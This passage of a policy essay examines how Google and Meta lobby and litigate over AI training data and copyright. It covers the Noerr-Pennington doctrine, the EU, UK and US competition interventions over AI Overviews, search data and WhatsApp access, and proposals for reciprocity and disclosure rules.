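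Government inaction also has different effects in the two countries. In the United States, developers can rely on fair use and keep training until a court stops them, so they gain from delay. Britain has no exception for commercial training, so delay there favours copyright owners, at least on paper. Google therefore sought the same freedom in different ways, asking the British government to change the law but being willing to let American courts interpret existing law. Britain's indecision also hurts Google less than it seems, because Google can train its models elsewhere.

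Companies may have had their greatest influence before the consultations began. The British government's preferred option was already close to what Google asked for, and Wei and colleagues' experts mentioned agenda-setting more often than any other kind of influence. But the EU had adopted a similar opt-out in 2019, so ministers could have got the idea from there. Choosing between these explanations would require the records of meetings held before December 2024 and the drafts written after them.

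Courts are a partial check on the firms' influence, because the parties must answer each other's evidence and judges must give reasons. They haven't accepted all of the developers' arguments. Meta won on fair use, but the judge thought that most training without permission would be unlawful, and ROSS lost. The Justice Department's statement supports the developers in New York, but Judge Stein can reject it, just as the Copyright Office rejected much of what the same companies told it.

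The British result suggests that public opposition can stop a rule more easily than it can create one. Creators had 88% of portal responses on their side and helped make the opt-out politically difficult, but they did not get a duty to license or even a duty to disclose.

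## Can competition law correct rules that favour firms on both sides?

American competition law places few limits on how a firm gets a rule it likes. If Google persuades a judge that training AI on copyrighted work is fair use, a competitor harmed by the ruling normally can't sue Google for seeking it. Competition authorities can act on how a firm later uses its position, and several have done so since 2025.

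### Asking for a favourable rule is lawful

The protection for asking the government for a law is called the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after two Supreme Court cases. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), truckers sued a group of railways that had paid for a publicity campaign against them. The campaign presented the railways' views as those of independent citizens, and it helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill allowing heavier trucks. The court held that antitrust law doesn't forbid people to seek a law, even if their aim is to ruin a competitor. It reasoned that governments need to hear what people want and that the Constitution protects the right to petition.

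*United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) is closer to the theory of raising rivals' costs. Besides the wage agreement that Williamson analysed, the mining union and the large coal companies had allegedly lobbied the Secretary of Labor for a minimum wage that small mines could hardly afford. The court said this lobbying was lawful, whatever its purpose.

In *California Motor Transport v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972), the court extended the protection to lawsuits and applications to agencies, but it also applied an exception for shams. Large trucking companies had allegedly opposed nearly every licence application from their smaller rivals, with or without grounds. Under that exception, someone who uses the process itself to harm a competitor, without caring about the result, can be liable.

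The test for whether a single lawsuit is a sham comes from a copyright case, *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993). Film studios had sued a hotel operator for renting videodiscs to guests and lost. The operator argued that the suit was a sham, but the Supreme Court disagreed and set two conditions. First, the suit must be objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could expect to win. Second, the plaintiff must have sued to hurt a competitor through the burden of litigation, which a court considers only if the first condition is met. The studios' claim had been reasonable when they made it, so their motive didn't matter.

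Dual-role firms pass this test easily. Thomson Reuters won against ROSS, and a winning suit can't be a sham. Google lost twice against SerpApi, but the judge agreed with it on several points of law, and Reddit has got further with a claim about the same lock. Google can therefore ask one court for freedom to copy and another for protection against copying without antitrust risk. Most of the record in this area consists of such requests.

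The doctrine does protect the firms with the most lawyers, but a court that punished selfish petitions would have to judge motives in nearly every lobbying campaign, and authors asking for paid licences are selfish petitioners too. The protection also has limits. It didn't cover the steel companies' packing of a standards meeting, because the Supreme Court held that the meeting didn't count as government. It also doesn't cover a refusal to license, a contract term or the design of a product.

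### Four interventions

Authorities have challenged both parts of the split rule, under which a firm freely copies other people's material and withholds its own. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Intervention | Legal basis | What it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission: Google's use of online content for AI | Abuse of dominance (Article 102 of the EU's main treaty) | Taking without a real choice to refuse, and withholding from rivals | Open since December 2025 |
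| UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA): Google's AI search features | Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | Taking without a real choice to refuse | Requirements imposed in June 2026 |
| US v. Google: search data | Section 2 of the Sherman Act, on monopolisation | Withholding from rivals | Ordered in September 2025; Google appealed |
| European Commission: Meta's WhatsApp terms | Abuse of dominance | Withholding from rivals | Interim order since June 2026; investigation open; Meta appealed |

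#### Google, publishers and YouTube

Of the four cases, only the European Commission's Google case covers the treatment of both publishers and rival developers. According to ICLE's *Groundhog Day for Publishers*, the Commission is asking whether Google uses publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode, its conversational search, without adequate payment or a meaningful way to opt out. It is also asking whether Google gives itself access to content that rival developers can't get on comparable terms.

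YouTube raises both questions, through its licence from uploaders and its ban on other developers' crawlers. The obvious remedies would have different effects on a musician who uploads a song. If the Commission made Google let her refuse training, she would gain control over Google's use of her song. If the Commission made YouTube admit rival developers, Google would lose an advantage, but five companies might train on her song instead of one. A remedy that solves both problems would have to open YouTube to rivals only as far as its uploaders agree.

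The Commission is still gathering evidence. It sent publishers a questionnaire about Google's AI opt-out, with answers due on 28 August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*). It also asked whether they planned to use the tool (The News International, 2026, *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out*). That is a sensible question, because the opt-out gives publishers little choice if none of them dares to use it.

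On 23 July 2026, the European Commission issued a decision against Google that is separate from this case. *Case DMA.100193* (2026) found that Google Search ranks Google's own services, such as shopping comparison and flights, more favourably than others. The Commission acted under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets rules in advance for the largest platforms. *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the fine was €460 million, about 0.13% of the turnover of Google's parent company, and that the finding doesn't cover AI Overviews.

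France's competition authority has gone further on the taking of content. In 2024 it sanctioned Google, partly for using publishers' content in its chatbot Bard, now Gemini, without telling them. Publishers also couldn't refuse this use without affecting how their work appeared elsewhere on Google. The authority could act quickly because Google had already made binding commitments in a dispute over news extracts. In August 2026 a French press association asked the same authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*).

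The British measure is the furthest along. On 3 June 2026 the CMA required Google to let publishers keep their content out of the answers in features such as AI Overviews, and out of training and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of material). According to ICLE, the CMA added fine-tuning after consultation because publishers warned that Google could otherwise get round the rule. Google must also rank ordinary results by objective, non-discriminatory criteria, including inside AI Overviews, which should stop it from quietly demoting sites that opt out.

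These requirements separate permissions that Google had bundled. Google-Extended never did this for AI Overviews. I expect large publishers to gain most, if only because they can threaten to leave and then negotiate. For other publishers, the choice may be unattractive. ICLE cites a study by Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman, which found that publishers may lose traffic by blocking AI crawlers. News sites would put more pressure on Google if they all opted out together, but agreeing to do so might itself break competition law.

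The British rules don't address withholding. A rival developer has no more access to YouTube than it had before.

#### Google's search data

The US case began with the billions of dollars Google paid Apple and others to make its search engine the default. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. In September 2025 he refused to break Google up, but ordered it to give "qualified competitors" some of its search index data and some records of how people interact with results. Google must also sell them search results for a limited period.

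Some AI developers can probably use this remedy. Judge Mehta regarded chatbots as the most serious threat to Google's search engine in years, and OpenAI had wanted access to Google's results. To qualify, a company must meet security and privacy conditions and show that it plans to compete in search or search advertising. OpenAI seems to qualify because ChatGPT has a search feature, but a company that makes a song generator would have trouble.

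The order doesn't supply training material, though. The index data help a competitor learn which pages exist and which are worth visiting, and the interaction records help it rank them. The competitor still has to collect the articles from sites that may refuse it, and it gets no YouTube videos. The order could be a lawful alternative for the kind of customer that now buys Google's results from SerpApi, but only if that customer wants to build a search product.

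The government had also asked the judge to let publishers keep their pages out of Google's AI products without leaving search, and he declined. So the American remedy requires Google to share some of the data it withholds, but does not restrict its use of publishers' pages in AI products. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the judge to suspend the data-sharing terms during the appeal.

In a parallel measure under the DMA, the European Commission ordered Google on 16 July 2026 to share search data and open Android to other companies' AI services, according to Euronews' *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services* (2026). ICLE points out that the DMA puts no comparable duty on a company like OpenAI, however large it grows, because standalone AI applications aren't on the law's list of services.

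#### Meta and WhatsApp

The WhatsApp cases concern access to users, not training data. In July 2025, Italy's competition authority began investigating how Meta had built its assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp. It widened the case in November, after Meta changed its terms to shut out other companies' general assistants, and ordered Meta in December to suspend those terms. The European Commission opened its own investigation that month. *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot* (Armellini, 2026) reports that Italy closed its case in June 2026 because the Commission's investigation had been extended to Italy.

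Meta's ban took effect elsewhere on 15 January 2026. In March, with the Commission threatening an order, Meta let the assistants back in for a fee. The Commission decided that the fee had the same effect in practice as the ban. Lawyers call charging a price that nobody can pay a constructive refusal to deal. Because such a price keeps rivals out, an order that only requires access achieves little.

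On 9 June the Commission therefore ordered Meta to restore the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, when access was free. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) gives Meta five working days to comply and sets a maximum fine of 10% of annual turnover. The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. It rests on findings "at first sight", not on a final ruling that Meta broke the law. The Commission had imposed interim measures only once before under its current rules, against the chip maker Broadcom in 2019.

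Meta replied that the Commission was letting "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for nothing, at the expense of European businesses that pay for it (Chan 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). This objection is worth taking seriously because the order does not distinguish between ChatGPT and a small assistant such as Luzia. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, also said that the fee was too high for competitors to sustain but did not say what it was. A capped fee might have been fairer than free access, although Meta itself charged nothing until it had an assistant to promote.

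The full decision, published on 20 October, rejects Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical strain justified the ban and that the fee had restored meaningful access, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, its law firm Slaughter and May says.

#### Why WhatsApp is an easier case than YouTube

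The Commission described Meta's conduct as a refusal of access to infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties". That wording affects which legal test applies. In *Bronner* (1998), a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network, and the EU's Court of Justice held that an owner must share such infrastructure only if competitors can't manage without it. In 2025, in a case about Google's Android Auto software for cars, the court relaxed this test for platforms that their owners built for outsiders to use. Meta built WhatsApp's business interface for outsiders, so the Commission didn't have to meet the *Bronner* standard.

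YouTube has never been open to crawlers that collect training data. Someone demanding access to it would probably have to show that no other source of video would do, or that Google discriminates in some other unlawful way. American law has a similar test that is harder to meet. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Supreme Court found a refusal to deal illegal when a ski company ended a profitable joint ticket with its smaller neighbour, but in *Trinko* (2004) it called that case close to the limit of what antitrust law forbids.

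Hart and Tirole's economic work supports treating a firm that withdraws access differently from one that never offered it, since others may have invested in reliance on that access. But the distinction now gives a platform planning its next interface a reason to admit only selected partners from the start.

### Is it too early to intervene?

In *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, law professor Barnett (2026) sees little basis for antitrust intervention at this stage. He compares regulators to the police in the film *Minority Report*, who arrest people for crimes they haven't committed yet. He points out that leading technology firms have often lost their lead quickly, including Nokia and BlackBerry, which once seemed unbeatable in mobile phones. He also finds that AI developers usually work with several large platforms at once, which reduces the danger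 that any one platform could shut out the others' partners.

ICLE also argues that putting an assistant inside a messaging app or an office program can improve the product and save users trouble. It adds that the forces that made earlier platforms so dominant look weaker for AI, since one person's chatbot doesn't improve much when a neighbour starts using it. ICLE accepts that a regulator can act too late as well as too early, but thinks authorities assume too readily that AI will repeat the history of search and social media.

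There is good evidence that new firms have been able to enter the AI market. OpenAI and Anthropic became leading developers without owning a search engine or a social network, and several platforms are competing hard with each other. Google has not simply extended its dominance to chatbots, as one might have predicted in 2022.

But the evidence is mostly about who can build a good model, while the WhatsApp case is about who can reach users. Barnett's finding about partnerships doesn't support Meta's position in that case, because Meta had no partnership with the assistants it excluded. Small assistants, unlike ChatGPT, may have no other way to find users.

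Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, answered the objection about timing. She said that the market could tip before the investigation ended and that the order only requires Meta to go back to what it was doing until January. She also noted that half of the complainants were American AI companies, which makes the order look less like protection for European companies. The case on Google's shopping service supports her worry about delay, since the Commission opened it in 2010, fined Google in 2017 and won the last appeal in 2024.

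Intervening by mistake would also probably do less harm than waiting by mistake. If the General Court finds that the Commission was wrong, Meta will have lost some fees and spent something on servers. If the Commission had waited and the ban turned out to be illegal, a small company might have closed years before the ruling. This is a good argument for temporary orders that restore an earlier situation, but a weaker one for permanent duties, where a wrong guess about the market lasts longer and is harder to undo.

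On publishers, ICLE objects that authorities are using competition law to settle a copyright question. It gives three examples in which a publisher could lose readers without any antitrust violation: a small start-up writes the summaries, Google offers them only in a separate app, or Google licenses articles from some publishers and not others. ICLE also cites a finding by the economists at Brazil's competition authority, in an earlier case about news extracts, that Google sent publishers more traffic than it took. Brazil reopened that investigation in 2026.

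ICLE is right that competition law can't guarantee publishers an income, and if a court finds AI summaries lawful under copyright, publishers would have little claim to one. But a publisher loses readers if it refuses Google and almost nothing if it refuses a start-up. That difference comes from Google's position in search, so it is a competition problem even if copyright law doesn't restrict summaries. An order to separate the two permissions would not decide whether summaries are lawful under copyright.

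The evidence on traffic also favours publishers more now than it did in the disputes over news extracts, as ICLE concedes. Mehrzad Khosravi and Hema Yoganarasimhan found that AI Overviews cut daily visits to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. Zhao and Berman found no clear loss of traffic for news publishers after ChatGPT's launch, but a decline after AI Overviews arrived. But another study found that discussions on Reddit gained from AI Overviews.

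ICLE would rather authorities examine whether Google uses its search engine to favour its own AI over other assistants. It seems odd to choose between that and the harm to publishers, which is part of how rivals get shut out. The articles that Google obtains by bundling make its answers better than those of an assistant that publishers have blocked.

Barnett's preferred remedy is stronger copyright enforcement, which he expects to produce licensing markets as it has for other kinds of content. That would help with the taking of content, but on its own it could make the withholding of content worse, because a platform like YouTube already has a licence from its uploaders.

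### Making firms offer what they ask for

Under a reciprocity condition, the law would let a developer use an exception for AI training, or rely on a shared standard, only if it offered its own material on the same terms. No government has adopted such a condition for AI training, so the evidence comes from elsewhere.

Countries have used reciprocity to influence each other's laws. The US Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 protected foreign companies' chip designs only if their governments were moving towards similar protection. Japan passed a law the next year, and the European Community followed in 1986. In 1996 the EU created a new right for makers of databases and extended it to foreign companies only if their countries offered comparable protection. The US Congress considered several bills but passed none. Reciprocity worked when the other side badly wanted the benefit and could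 easily offer the same in return.

The example of the platform and the start-up leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose that a developer may copy the outside owners' 10 units for free if it opens its own material, and must otherwise pay p for each. If the platform opens its 8 units, it competes with the start-up and earns 30. If it stays closed, it drives the start-up out and earns 45 less 10p, so it will stay closed unless p is above 1.5. At a p of 0.7, which was enough to bankrupt the start-up earlier, the platform would still rather pay than open its material.

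The platform would accept the condition more readily if it could charge for its material. At 0.5 a unit, it would collect 4 from the start-up and earn 34, so it would open at any p above 1.1. But outside owners, such as newspapers and photographers, would still receive nothing from a developer that complies, so they would have reason to oppose the whole scheme.

A condition of this kind could also harm the people whose work a platform hosts. It would be unfair to let Google train on newspapers in exchange for giving other companies access to musicians' recordings. A workable version would apply only to the platform's own barriers, such as its terms and technical locks. YouTube already lets creators allow outside companies to train on their videos, and a reciprocity rule could require it to give those companies practical access, at cost, whenever a creator has agreed. The rule could also require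 YouTube to give creators the same choice about training by Google.

Lastly, the rule would have to protect companies with nothing to swap. When chip makers trade patents with each other, companies without patents to trade are at a disadvantage. A FRAND-style promise to offer fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms could protect them, though people can argue for a long time about what such a promise means, as they did over Wi-Fi royalties.

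### Making commenters declare both interests

Requiring disclosure would be easier. A firm that responds to a consultation would have to list the services and collections it owns that the proposed rule would cover, and say whether it would accept the rule for them. Meta's letter to the Copyright Office, for instance, would have had to mention the posts on Facebook and Instagram. The requirement would be compatible with the right to petition because the firm could still ask for any rule it wanted.

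Two existing disclosure rules are partial models, though neither covers interests on both sides. American appeals courts require most people who file amicus briefs to say whether a party to the case wrote or paid for the brief. The IETF requires participants to disclose patents they know of that their own proposals would need, but not to name their employers.

The best evidence for disclosure concerns hidden interests. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Marianne Bertrand and four colleagues matched American companies' charitable donations with comments on proposed federal rules. Non-profits were more likely to comment on the same rule as a company soon after receiving its money, and their comments resembled the company's more closely than other non-profits' did. A line disclosing the donation could keep officials from mistakenly counting such comments as independent support. Trade associations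 pose a similar problem, because a reader of a CCIA submission may not know which members own what.

The benefit would be smaller for Google, because officials already know that it owns YouTube. The question about accepting the same rule would still be useful, because a firm that wants an opt-out for newspapers and an opt-in for itself would have to say so in public and explain why.

Disclosure can also backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When those advisers had to reveal this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Officials may do better than these volunteers, since they read submissions from several opposed groups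 and have time to check them.

A duty to disclose also needs consequences for breaking it. The US Federal Trade Commission found in 2006 that the chip designer Rambus had hidden its patent plans from a body that set standards for computer memory. An appeals court overturned the ruling two years later, partly because the agency hadn't shown that the body would have chosen a different standard if it had known about the plans. The court also doubted that the body's vague disclosure policy had required as much as the agency claimed. A consultation could avoid both problems by asking specific questions and setting aside any submission that doesn't answer them.
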